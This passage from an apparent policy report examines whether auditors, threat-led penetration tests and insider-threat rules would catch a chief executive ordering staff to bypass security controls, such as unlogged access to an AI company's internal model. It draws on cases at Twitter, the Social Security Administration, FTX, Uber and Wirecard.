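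An auditor's reputation also suffers only if somebody discovers the mistake. If the chance of exposure in the large-firm example falls from 1% to 0.1%, the expected cost of leniency drops to $100,000 and leniency becomes profitable again. A missed bypass by a chief executive could easily be that hard to discover. Customers would notice a theft of their data sooner or later, but they may never learn that the executive used an internal model without logs.

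Liability has the same weakness, because nobody can sue over an error that remains hidden. Even when a customer discovers an error, liability may ultimately fall on the organizations that relied on the report, a concern Jackson Lewis attributes to some observers. If a company's internal model is dangerous, the people at risk might be members of the public who had never seen the report.

Public inspection can strengthen both kinds of discipline. An oversight board inspects the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the board found significantly fewer audits with insufficient evidence in its 2025 inspections than in its 2024 inspections. One year's improvement doesn't prove that the inspections caused it.

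### Who else could pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that competition for contracts from the companies under examination can turn audits into "rubber stamping", as it says happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. An appendix sets out several alternatives to this arrangement, which the paper calls "auditee pays". The table lists them, with the difficulty each would probably face if the chief executive were the threat.

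| Who pays | Possible advantage | Difficulty when a leader is the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they misjudge a risk | A policy may not cover deliberate acts by executives, and the company can change insurers |
| A pool run by a regulator | The auditor's income need not depend on the client's approval | The regulator needs the authority and the will to act on findings |
| Business customers in high-stakes sectors | They depend on the product's safety | They may care little about internal models that they never use |
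| An industry-wide levy | A small charge could pay for many more audits | The leaders of the audited companies could control the body that spends it |
| A mixture of these | One payer has less influence | Each payer may expect another to investigate |

Brundage and colleagues think that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. They call for research rather than recommending one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The pool run by a regulator is closest to the arrangement in Gujarat, if the regulator also assigns the auditors and rechecks some of their work.

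Changing who pays also wouldn't make assessors fully independent. An assessor who needs a company's permission to examine its next model may soften criticism to keep that access, even if a charity pays the assessor's salary.

Some of the paper's other proposals could start sooner. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to clients, that standard contract terms make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. A further rule could require a company that replaces its auditor to explain why to its board and the readers of its reports, and to let the departing auditor respond. A chief executive could still dismiss an auditor who had found his account, but the auditor would have a chance to tell the board and those readers about it.

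## Whether penetration tests ever imitate an executive

Auditors mostly look for traces of an order that the chief executive has already given. A penetration test, in which authorized testers attack the company's systems and see who notices, could show in advance what would happen if he gave one. In the most ambitious version, a threat-led penetration test, the testers spend months imitating a particular kind of attacker. Financial regulators in the UK and the EU publish detailed rules for these tests, which show whether the testers ever imitate an executive.

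### How a threat-led test works

The UK scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014. Regulators usually ask a bank or other important financial firm to undergo a test, though a firm can volunteer. The 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets out the current rules. The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, which national authorities can adopt and adapt. The current version is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

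The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires some financial firms, chosen by the authorities, to undergo such a test at least every three years. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how the largest banks can use TIBER-EU to meet this requirement. Only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding.

A test begins with a decision about which of the firm's activities to attack. The firm then hires a threat intelligence company to study who might want to attack the firm and what they could find out beforehand. The company uses this research to write scenarios, each with an attacker, a motive and a target. A team of testers turns the scenarios into a plan with "flags", which are specific goals such as gaining the ability to alter a certain set of records.

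The testers then attack the live systems. Under TIBER-EU this stage lasts at least 12 weeks. Only a small group at the firm, called the control team (the "control group" in CBEST), knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real attack. The control team can stop the test if it might cause damage. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network.

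Afterwards, the testers and security staff review the attack together, and the firm writes a plan to fix what went wrong. Neither scheme gives a pass or fail. A CBEST test takes about 9 to 12 months on average, and the regulator then follows the repairs for another 6 to 12 months or longer.

### Who approves the scenarios, and who knows about the test

| Decision | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
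| Scope | The regulator picks the business services, the control group proposes the systems, and an executive sponsor at the firm signs off | The control team drafts it, the firm's management body approves it, and the authority validates it |
| Scenarios | The intelligence company writes them and the regulator agrees to them at a workshop | The intelligence company proposes them, the head of the control team selects at least three, and the authority's test manager approves the report that describes them |
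| Attack plan | The control group approves it | The control team and the test manager approve it |
| Members of the control team | A few senior people who would hear about a serious security incident, and experts on the systems | A team leader, experts, and usually one top executive |

The top executive on the control team is typically the chief operating, information, technology or information security officer, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025). CBEST gives the same four roles as examples. The chief executive is on neither list, though the schemes don't bar chief executives from the team. A chief executive will probably know about a TIBER-EU test anyway, because they usually sit on the management body, which has to approve the scope and be told about progress.

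Outsiders have more influence over these tests than over a SOC 2 examination or an ISO/IEC 27001 audit. In a CBEST test, the regulator chooses the services to be tested, so a firm cannot quietly leave out an important one. The firm still hires and pays the testers, but the Bank of England makes them responsible for telling the regulator if they suspect the firm of manipulating the test. Its examples of manipulation include leaving vulnerable systems out of scope, warning the security team, altering the final report and pressing the testers for a good result. In the EU, the authority can refuse to certify that a test followed the rules, and the ECB can make a large bank repeat it.

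However, both schemes exist to protect the financial system. CBEST covers services that a firm provides to others and whose failure could harm customers or markets. TIBER-EU covers functions whose disruption would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. An AI company that copied either definition could leave out the research cluster, as it could under SOC 2, because no customer depends on the cluster. TIBER-EU lets a firm add other systems but doesn't require it to.

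### An impostor, an insider and a real order

People who claim that a penetration test "covers the chief executive" could mean any of three scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens in the test | Position in the guidance | What it could reveal about the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | An outsider pretends to be the chief executive | TIBER-EU allows ruses by email, by phone and in person | Whether the administrator checks who is asking |
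| Insider access | The testers start with an employee's account | CBEST firms should always discuss malicious insiders, and TIBER-EU lets the control team supply access | Whether anybody notices the new account or the missing logs |
| Genuine order | The real chief executive tells an employee to bypass a control | The scenario rules of both schemes do not mention it | Whether the administrator refuses or reports the order |

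Impersonating an executive tests almost the opposite problem from the one in the example, though the two sound similar. An administrator who receives a suspicious request in the chief executive's name should call him to confirm it, which exposes a false request. In the example the order is real, so the chief executive would confirm it. A company could therefore train its staff to catch every impostor and make them more willing to obey the real chief executive, because they have learned that a confirmed request is safe.

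A test with insider access is more useful. The Bank of England's foreword recommends simulating "highly privileged internal attackers", because a firm may have weaker defences inside its network than at the edge. The testers and the control group agree on the account's type and level of access, and the test may use a real employee's profile and device. Testers who start with administrator rights could check whether creating an unapproved account or excluding a user from the logs sets off an alarm.

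But the imagined insider in such a test has already decided to cheat, so the test cannot show whether an honest administrator would refuse an executive's order. It may also overstate how much protection the alarm gives. During the test, a security analyst who sees the logging change treats it as an attack. If the chief executive had really ordered the change, the analyst would ask the administrator about it, learn of the order, and perhaps close the case.

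### Whether anyone has tested a genuine order

Neither the CBEST guide nor the TIBER-EU framework describes a test in which a real executive gives a real improper order. This is only weak evidence that nobody has run one, because firms and regulators keep the results of individual tests confidential. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), for example, combines lessons from recent tests at several firms. A bank could have tested its staff's response to such an order without the test appearing in public documents, and a company outside finance could have done so without telling a regulator.

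The rules may allow a test to imitate an executive. In CBEST, the intelligence company should consider insiders who act alone and those who take part in somebody else's attack. The second group could include an administrator who carries out an attack on a chief executive's instructions. But scenarios should be probable and based on real attacks, so the intelligence company would need examples of executives who had given such instructions.

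TIBER-EU allows one of the three scenarios to be a "scenario-X", which need not be based on evidence about known attackers if it is especially relevant to the firm. At a frontier AI company, this could reasonably be an executive's order for unlogged access to an unguarded model. The testers would have to get logging turned off as part of the test, because the control team should not switch off security controls to give the testers a leg-up.

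### The chief executive's consent

Under CBEST, testers must have permission to test every system in scope so that they do not breach the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's law against hacking. Under TIBER-EU, they work under contract with the "full consent" of the firm. Leadership normally gives that consent, so it can prevent a test that would imitate its own orders.

The chief executive can know about the test in advance, much as a manager knows about a fire drill, because the test is meant to show what the administrator does. He would play himself and order the administrator to give him unlogged access. But he could warn the administrator, or suggest testing one who is known to be stubborn. He might also give the order half-heartedly and accept the first refusal, whereas an executive who really wanted unlogged access would keep pressing.

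Testers cannot reproduce all the pressure a real executive can put on staff. TIBER-EU contracts should forbid testers to blackmail, threaten or bribe employees. The ban is right, but tests under it will probably make staff look braver than they would be if their jobs were really at risk. The company learns something important if the administrator gives in even to a polite request, but it learns less if he refuses, because he might still give in to a threat.

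A board could avoid some of these difficulties by authorizing the test itself and telling the chief executive as little as possible. Because he would not be taking part, the testers would have to impersonate him or wait for him to give a real order. The guidance does not describe such an arrangement, and lawyers would have to confirm that the board could consent for the company without him.

The control team creates another difficulty. Under a European Commission regulation (2025), the team learns when staff detect the test and, where needed, contains their response. This keeps a false alarm from reaching the police or shutting down a payment system. But in a test of a genuine order, the best result might be for the administrator to report the order to the board or a regulator. The control team would need to let the report go far enough to show that it would have arrived, then quickly explain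 that the order was part of a test.

The team's members are also a poor substitute for the people who would handle a real report. A chief information security officer who receives the administrator's complaint during the test knows that the chief executive has agreed to the test, but after a real order would have to decide whether to confront the chief executive.

### The risk to the administrator

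A technical test can embarrass a security team, but testing whether an administrator will obey an improper order from the head of the company puts one person in a difficult position. If he refuses, he has said no to the most powerful person there, who may hold it against him even after everyone learns that the order was staged. If he obeys, his employer has a record of him breaking the rules on his own boss's instructions. Disciplining him would be unfair, and it would make his colleagues fear being tested more than being given such an order.

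The existing rules only partly protect the employee being tested. CBEST testers must remove staff names from their report before the regulator sees it, but the chief executive already knows whom he asked. TIBER-EU testers must set ethical limits on how they deceive staff and explain how they will protect people's privacy. Neither rule stops a manager from holding a refusal against the employee a year later. A company that wanted to run this test would need to promise in advance that no employee would suffer for agreeing or refusing, and somebody other than the chief executive would have to enforce the promise.

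### Whether staff would refuse

A 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues gives some idea of what to expect. A stranger telephoned hospital nurses, claimed to be a doctor, and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the box. The drug was a harmless placebo. Hospital rules did not allow such orders by phone, yet 21 of 22 nurses set out to obey before an observer stopped them.

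In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result when they used a drug that the nurses knew well and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. Both studies are small and old, and a hospital ward differs from an AI company in many ways, but the second suggests that an administrator is more likely to refuse if he understands the danger and can ask a colleague about it. An order to keep the sessions secret would stop him from asking.

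Neither experiment involved anyone who could fire the nurse. Hofling's caller was a stranger, which makes the nurses' obedience more striking, but they had no boss who would have confirmed the order if they had checked. We therefore can't predict from these results how many administrators would obey a chief executive.

A company could avoid the risks of a live test by discussing the order in a meeting. After a TIBER-EU test, the testers and security staff hold a joint exercise where they can talk through alternative scenarios, which could include a request from the chief executive. The discussion might reveal that nobody knows whom to tell, but it is a poor way to find out who would refuse. Hofling and colleagues also described their situation to 12 other nurses and asked what they would do, and 10 said they would not give the drug.

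## When executives ordered bypasses, and what outside auditors saw

In some documented cases, leaders ordered staff to bypass a control, and in a few of these, outside assessors were present. The cases became public because somebody talked, a company collapsed or a court took testimony. They don't show how often leaders order bypasses, and orders that staff quietly obey are the least likely to become public. Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the dispute.

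### Twitter, 2022

Twitter, now called X, was already bound by an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, when Elon Musk bought it on 27 October 2022. The FTC had accused the company of targeting advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people gave for account security. In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, control access to every database of users' information, assess the risks of new products before launch, and have an outside assessor examine its privacy and security programme.

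The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023) describes what happened next. It is one side's argument in a lawsuit, but it quotes former employees who testified under oath.

Musk became chief executive and sole director, and took charge of the privacy and security programme. Layoffs on 4 November removed about half the staff, and within days the chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer had resigned. Seth Wilson, who ran threat management, asked Musk whom staff should now tell about security incidents. Musk answered, "just go straight to me". Because there were no other directors, staff had nobody inside the company to tell if the incident was one of Musk's own instructions.

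In early December, Musk reportedly told staff to give an outside journalist "full access to everything at Twitter", with "No limits at all". The access was for the Twitter Files, which X describes as an invitation to independent journalists to examine how the previous management had moderated content and dealt with the government. Staff assigned the journalist a laptop and an internal account, and the plan was to give the account more privileges than an average employee's.

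Longtime security employees then intervened because they feared that the access would expose users' private information and break the FTC's order. The journalists instead worked with employees who looked things up for them. The FTC (2024) concluded in a letter to a congressional committee that Musk had directed employees to do things that would have violated the order, though this is the agency's judgement and not a court's.

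This is the closest real match to the order in the example, and staff limited it. They had two advantages over the administrator in the example: several of them knew about the instruction, and they could point to a legal order that bound the company whatever Musk wanted. The compromise could still have made an auditor's job harder, because when an employee searches on a journalist's behalf, the log will probably show only the employee's name.

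Other instructions from the same weeks met less resistance:

- Company policy did not let data leave a data centre on a server that nobody had wiped. Musk ordered a move that left staff days or weeks to carry it out. Wilson testified that they had no time to devise a process that followed the policy, and the servers travelled unwiped.
- Musk insisted on launching a paid verification service, Twitter Blue, immediately. The former chief privacy officer testified that the security and privacy review did not follow the company's process. Twitter suspended the service a day after launch, following reports of impersonation.
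- Wilson received a screenshot of a text message from Musk that demanded immediate access to certain systems for an executive assistant and threatened to fire anybody who stood in the way. Wilson thought the access did not fit the assistant's job.

Three or four incidents are too few to show that staff hold firm when a law is at stake and give way when only company policy is. The FTC's order also required a risk assessment before a launch like Twitter Blue's, so more than company policy was at stake in that case. The text message is a real example of the kind of threat that penetration testers must not make.

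### Twitter's assessor resigns

Twitter had hired the accounting firm EY to carry out the assessment that the FTC required, which was due by 25 July 2023. EY planned to start work on site in January, but in December Twitter replied that it lacked the resources to support the work. EY asked again at least once a week until February, when Twitter proposed to begin on 15 March. EY doubted that this left enough time to test every control.

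By then EY's main contact at the company had changed six times in two months. Two of the departed executives testified that nobody was responsible for about half the controls in the security programme and 37% of those in the privacy programme. David Roque, the EY partner in charge, wondered whether anybody was left who could sign the representation letter. EY resigned on 27 February 2023 without producing a report.

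EY therefore expressed no opinion on access controls during the weeks when Musk gave his instructions. This was not an audit failure, since the lack of a suitable signatory was itself useful evidence. A less careful firm might have accepted a signature from whoever held the job at the time.

X Corp. blames the FTC for part of what happened. Its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) quotes Roque's testimony that he felt the FTC "was trying to influence the outcome of the engagement before it had started". He also testified that FTC staff gave him a list of procedures they expected EY to perform and told him to expect serious follow-up if the report lacked certain findings.

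The U.S. Department of Justice had already answered this complaint in 2023, arguing that the company's own information had revealed gaps in its controls, so FTC staff would have been surprised by a report that found none. The order also requires the assessor to look for gaps and to explain the evidence behind each conclusion. Roque said the conversations focused on getting the right information, and he did not name them as a reason for resigning.

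Both sides have a point. A regulator who tells an assessor which findings to expect puts pressure on the assessor's independence, even if the regulator turns out to be right, much as a client does by hinting at the opposite findings. But EY wrote no report that this pressure could have distorted, and it said it left because of the schedule, the lack of staff and executive turnover.

The journalists revealed their access themselves when one of them tweeted on 8 December 2022 that her team had "extensive, unfiltered access" to Twitter's internal communications and systems. FTC staff saw that this contradicted what Twitter had told them about its controls. They asked questions, took testimony from former employees and learned that the journalists' access was narrower than the tweets implied. X objects that the FTC also demanded journalists' names and the purpose of their access, and it regards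 those demands as an attack on free speech. The FTC replies that it wanted to know only about users' data, that Twitter understood this, and that staff accepted an answer limited to that subject.

In 2023, X asked a federal court to end or modify its settlement and to halt the FTC's planned deposition of Musk (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order*, 2023). According to the FTC, the attempt to end the settlement failed.

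FTI Consulting replaced EY and has completed two assessments. X Corp. quotes FTI as concluding that X "implemented and maintained" the required programme from May 2023 to May 2025. FTI also noted that X's leadership had promoted a culture of security and privacy. That period began more than five months after the journalists got their access, so the conclusion does not show what happened in December 2022. FTI's earlier assessment may have covered that month.

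X has petitioned the FTC to set the order aside, partly on the grounds that everyone responsible for the original failures has left. That argument is stronger for the misuse of phone numbers, which happened under the old management, than for the December 2022 instructions, which came from the new management. The FTC (2026) invited public comment on the petition in June 2026.

### The Social Security Administration, 2025

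Twitter staff resisted an instruction that bypassed the rules, whereas the dispute at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) concerns a decision made through the agency's formal procedures.

The agency's NUMIDENT database holds what people write on applications for a Social Security card, including their parents' names and Social Security numbers. Two controls protected it. Agency policy allowed only the infrastructure division to administer systems in the agency's cloud, and each system needed an authorization to operate under NIST's framework.

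Most of the detailed evidence comes from the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), a letter that lawyers for Borges, the agency's chief data officer, sent to Congress and a federal watchdog. Borges learned much of what it describes from colleagues and internal documents, and the agency disputes his main conclusions.

On 10 June 2025, according to Borges, an employee aligned with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, asked for a cloud environment that could receive a copy of NUMIDENT. Over the next day, the request grew into one for full administrative access. A career official responded with a risk acceptance form that rated the request as very high risk and listed four problems:

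- The environment had no authorization to operate.
- The developers planned to import NUMIDENT and could import other sensitive data too. Unauthorized access to NUMIDENT would have a "catastrophic impact".
- They could open the system to the public.
- They could install cloud services that the government had not approved.

The official recommended that the developers avoid real data, work with the infrastructure division and obtain an authorization. Because the risk was so high, policy required approval from the chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, who had previously worked for DOGE, the group making the request.

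On 23 June, career staff approved administrative access but held back the data until they understood how the agency would monitor it. Borges alleges that Michael Russo, a former chief information officer with ties to DOGE, later approved the transfer.

In July, Moghaddassi signed a provisional authorization to operate, which NPR (2025) has seen. He wrote that "the business need is higher than the security risk" and that he accepted all the risks. Risk acceptances are rarely this explicit about the tradeoff. This one names the person responsible, but the people whose data was at risk had no say in the decision.

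The agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, rejected the allegations in a letter to a Senate committee. According to Bisignano (2025), the acting chief information security officer had reviewed the claim that the data sat in an unsecured environment and found it unfounded. Bisignano said the data was on a secured, continuously monitored server in the agency's own cloud, denied any unauthorized access to it, and said the process "did not diverge from standard agency processes".

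If he is right about the process, the case is better evidence about the framework than about the people involved. The agency follows NIST's process, under which Moghaddassi could accept a risk that career staff had called very high. An auditor checking whether the system had an authorization would have found one, signed by the official required by policy.

By contrast, in an earlier episode Borges describes, a court restricted DOGE's access to the agency's data on 20 March 2025, and staff revoked it. The next evening, senior career officials with administrator rights received instructions to restore access for two DOGE employees. Borges was told that staff granted all 42 access profiles requested, some with broader rights than before. On 24 March, the agency's information security office revoked the profiles that lacked a formal request.

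Another group of profiles, from about a week earlier, allegedly identified users by their equipment rather than by a personal PIN. Actions under such a profile may leave no record tied to a particular person, with much the same result as keeping the chief executive's sessions out of the logs.

Comparing live access with the paperwork apparently exposed the informal bypass within three days. The summer's authorization, however, had paperwork, and it became public because Borges objected. He raised his concerns inside the agency on 6 August and, through his lawyers, with Congress on 26 August. His job required him to see everyone who could access the agency's data, yet he had learned of the copy from other people's reports. The agency says he had not first spoken to the colleagues who oversee security.

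A federal law requires a yearly evaluation of the agency's security programme, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General hired EY, an outside auditor, to carry out the one for fiscal 2025. Bisignano also told the Senate that the agency's cloud environment undergoes a yearly audit. Neither fact establishes that an auditor had looked at this authorization before Borges spoke up, so the case does not show that an audit failed.

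The story became less clear on 16 January 2026, when the government filed corrections to statements it had made in a lawsuit over DOGE's access. Senators questioned the agency about them, as Bisignano (2026) acknowledges. Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy outlet, described the filing as partly validating Borges, but in an interview carried by WGBH, Borges distinguished his disclosure about NUMIDENT from the matters in the filing. The corrections may make his general concerns more credible, but they don't settle whether the copy was secure.

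### FTX and Uber

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a control that automatically closed customers' positions when their losses threatened to exceed their collateral. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX, testified in 2023 that Bankman-Fried had told him and a colleague to write code that exempted Alameda from the control. They did, and Alameda could then withdraw billions of dollars that belonged to other customers. The shortfall emerged in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw money that FTX no longer had. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

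The accounting firm Prager Metis audited FTX's financial statements, but not its security. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the firm had falsely claimed to follow professional standards in these audits and had failed to understand the extra risk created by FTX's relationship with Alameda. The firm settled, so no court tested the allegations. Financial auditors would not normally read the exchange's code, but they do routinely examine a large debt owed by the chief executive's other company.

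At Uber, the outsider was the FTC, which was investigating the company's security after a 2014 breach. During the investigation, in November 2016, hackers told Uber that they had taken data on tens of millions of users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, had testified to the FTC about ten days earlier. He arranged to have the hackers paid $100,000 through a programme meant to reward honest researchers, in return for signing agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Staff who knew about the breach kept it from the FTC.

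Uber disclosed the breach a year later, after a new chief executive took over and ordered an investigation. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. The FTC could question executives under oath, which a SOC 2 auditor can't do, but it had no reason to ask about the breach and still depended on Uber to mention it.

### A disputed account from OpenAI

According to one contested account, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, misdescribed legal advice on whether a GPT-4 model needed a review by the company's safety board. The account has drawn denials, and it isn't reliable evidence that Altman misled anybody.

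It does describe an unusually easy way to get around a control. If a leader says that the lawyers see no need for a review, a colleague who believes him will think the rule does not apply, so the leader doesn't have to order anyone to break it. The colleague can check with the lawyers, and an assessor can ask to see the advice in writing. But a SOC 2 auditor or an ISO/IEC 27001 certifier would have had little reason to ask unless the company had included the safety review in the controls in scope.

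### Why the audits missed them

| Case | What an outsider had examined | Main reason no audit caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Nothing yet, because EY had not begun its testing | No relevant audit had taken place |
| Social Security Administration | The agency's security programme, once a year | A senior official had formally authorized it |
| FTX | Financial statements | The code was probably outside the scope, and the auditor allegedly misjudged the tie to Alameda |
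| Uber | Security practices, in an FTC investigation | The investigators relied on what the company told them |
| OpenAI (disputed) | No known outside audit of the safety-board decision | No relevant audit had taken place |

FTX is the only plausible example of an audit that failed, and the allegation there concerns a financial audit. In the other cases, the auditor had not started work, had no known reason to look at the decision, or was an investigator who never heard about the event.

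Each case also needed a different remedy. A wider audit scope might have exposed FTX's exemption, which was in code that an auditor could have read. It would have done little at the Social Security Administration, where the auditor would have needed the power to question a valid signature. At Uber, an assessor could have compared payments to hackers with the company's list of security incidents instead of asking management whether any had occurred. Twitter needed an assessor who could start on time whether or not the company was ready.

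## Audits and inspections that presume leaders may cheat

Under their professional standards, auditors of financial statements must assume in every audit that managers may override controls, even when there is no sign of dishonesty. The US nuclear regulator requires plants to prepare for an attack with inside help, and international nuclear inspectors plan for the possibility that a whole government is lying to them.

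### Management override in financial audits

Auditors in many countries follow standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which also inspects their work.

The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) requires auditors to treat managers overriding controls as a fraud risk "irrespective of the auditor's assessment" of how likely it is. It applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, but the version it replaces already presumes this risk at every company. An auditor who has known a chief executive for ten years and trusts her completely must still test for it. The IAASB reasons that management fraud is harder to detect than employee fraud because managers can alter the records and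 set aside the controls that would stop an employee.

The US standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, describes something even closer to the order in the example: "Management can either direct employees to perpetrate fraud or solicit their help". The SOC 2 criteria do not mention management override by name.

Both standards then require tests for override, including tests of journal entries, the individual records of sales, payments and corrections that make up a company's accounts. The auditor asks the staff who process the entries whether they have noticed anything unusual, then tests a selection, especially from the end of the reporting period. The IAASB also requires evidence that the list of entries is complete. Under AS 2401, an entry may be suspicious if it is a round number, has little or no explanation, or was made by someone who does not normally make entries. Auditors must test specific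 entries even if the company's controls over them work well.

Auditors also compare management's past estimates with what happened. Suppose management predicted last year that 2% of customers would fail to pay, and 6% did. One such error may be bad luck, but if management is too optimistic every year, always by just enough to reach its profit target, the auditor has reason to suspect bias in this year's estimates too.

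The third test covers large transactions that are unusual for the company. Under AS 2401, the auditor checks whether the company approved the transaction according to its own rules, but must also ask what it was for, whether it makes commercial sense and whether management has discussed it with the board. Looking beyond approval is probably the most useful difference from the security reviews, in which the chief executive's signature can count as proof that a control worked.

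The IAASB also requires auditors to vary what they test and when, so that managers cannot predict it. It bars them from favouring evidence that supports management's account. Under AS 2401, auditors of a US listed company who find fraud by senior management should report it directly to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, before issuing their opinion.

None of this would lead a financial auditor to examine the chief executive's account. These auditors look for fraud that distorts the financial statements enough to matter to investors, and an afternoon with an unguarded model might cost the company only a few hundred dollars in computing. The IAASB's definition of fraud also requires deception, so, like the SOC 2 guide's definition, it fits an openly given order poorly.

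### Lying to auditors, and visits without warning

A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule also bars directors and officers of a listed company from making materially false statements to its auditor, and from coercing, manipulating or misleading the auditor in ways that could make the financial statements misleading. The second ban extends to people acting under their direction. This gives employees a good reason to refuse such orders, because obeying could put them in breach of the rule too.

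The rule protects audits of the accounts that companies file with the SEC. A chief executive who lied to a SOC 2 auditor might break a contract or another law, but this rule would not normally apply.

A separate SEC rule requires many investment advisers who control their clients' money or securities to have an independent accountant verify those assets once a year. The accountant chooses the date, gives no warning, and varies it from year to year, so the head of the firm cannot borrow money to fill the accounts for the day of the visit. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day.

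The SEC strengthened this rule in 2009, after Bernard Madoff's investment firm turned out to have stolen billions of dollars from its clients. But the adviser still hires and pays the accountant, and many fund managers can avoid the surprise visit by sending investors audited accounts each year.

### How often external audits find fraud

The best-known figures on workplace fraud come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Owners and executives committed about 16% of the frauds. The median loss from their frauds was $475,000, compared with $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees.

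Tips exposed 43% of the frauds and external audits only about 2%, although 83% of the organizations had external audits of their financial statements. The comparison is somewhat unfair to auditors because most of the cases involved theft or misuse of assets, often in amounts too small for a financial auditor to pursue, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The frauds that external audits found were large, with a median loss of more than $300,000, about three times the median for all cases. The data also cannot show how many executives decided against fraud because they expected an audit.

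The sample also contains no undiscovered frauds, because ACFE asked certified fraud examiners about cases they had investigated themselves, and about 43% of the cases come from the United States and Canada. An owner with no boss is unlikely to hire somebody to investigate him, which suggests that leaders commit more than 16% of frauds. But organizations may be more willing to pay for an investigation when the loss is large, which would make executives' frauds seem more common than they are. The figures are much weaker evidence for any exact share of frauds than for the claim that executives cause larger losses.

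Employees provided more than half of the tips. Whistleblowers who did not use a hotline or similar channel most often told their direct supervisor (32%), which would help little if the supervisor had relayed the chief executive's order. After somebody discovered a fraud, management heard about it in 64% of cases and the board in 25%.

ACFE also found that organizations with surprise audits had median losses about 50% lower than those without, and took about half as long to discover fraud. However, all 18 controls in the survey were associated with smaller losses and faster detection. Careful organizations probably have many of these controls at once, so it is hard to say how much of the difference surprise audits caused.

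### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts in the Philippines probably did not exist. EY, which later resigned as Twitter's assessor, had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade. Prosecutors charged Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, who denied wrongdoing.

Cash should be among the easiest things to audit, because the auditor can ask the bank. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY did not check directly with a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to keep large sums, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Wirecard later claimed the money was at two Philippine banks, which said the documents showing this were false. EY called the affair an elaborate fraud meant to deceive investors and auditors. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator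 fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and certain others.

The PCAOB warns in its standards that an outsider who is part of a fraud may send the auditor a false confirmation, and that auditors rarely check whether documents are authentic and are not trained to do so. Presuming that people may be dishonest achieves little if the auditor then accepts evidence they supply, such as an administrator's list of accounts.

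Much of the early evidence against Wirecard came from journalists and a company lawyer who became a whistleblower, which fits ACFE's finding about tips. The fraud could not last because the cash was missing and someone would eventually ask the banks for it.

### Insiders at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear power plants and certain fuel facilities to defend "with high assurance" against a "design basis threat", which the NRC defines as a general description of the adversaries who might try to sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material. The NRC writes this description itself, so a plant's management cannot leave out a threat it finds embarrassing, as management can in a SOC 2 examination.

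The rule once covered leaders almost explicitly. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), a proposal to revise it, gives both the old and new wording. The old rule on sabotage described an insider threat that included "an employee (in any position)". The old rule on theft used the same phrase and added a conspiracy between "individuals in any position". The NRC proposed to replace this wording with "An internal threat" because it wanted flexibility in defining the threat "without adding details that may be useful to an adversary".

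The change took effect in April 2007, and the short wording was still in force in July 2026, according to *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulation. The public rule therefore covers a plant manager or chief executive only by implication. The details are in confidential documents, which may or may not mention senior managers.

The current rule is clearer about what an insider might do. An insider may let attackers in, give them information, or "disable alarms and communications", which is much like switching off the chief executive's logs. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final version of the revision, explains that the regulator dropped the word "individual" so that the threat could include several insiders. Dual authorization has a similar weakness, because both approvers may obey the same executive.

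The NRC requires plants to defend only against threats that a private security force could reasonably handle, and it left active defence against air attacks to the military and other federal agencies. Similarly, a company's guards and administrators cannot be the only defence against the leader who commands them, so part of that defence has to come from outside the company.

The NRC has also run mock attacks, called "force-on-force" exercises, at power plants since 1991. The simulated attackers match the design basis threat, which includes inside help, so they could know the layout or have an accomplice who turns off an alarm. Like penetration tests that start from an insider's account, these exercises do not show whether a loyal guard would turn off the alarm if the plant manager told him to. The public description of the threat does not call for an exercise that tests this.

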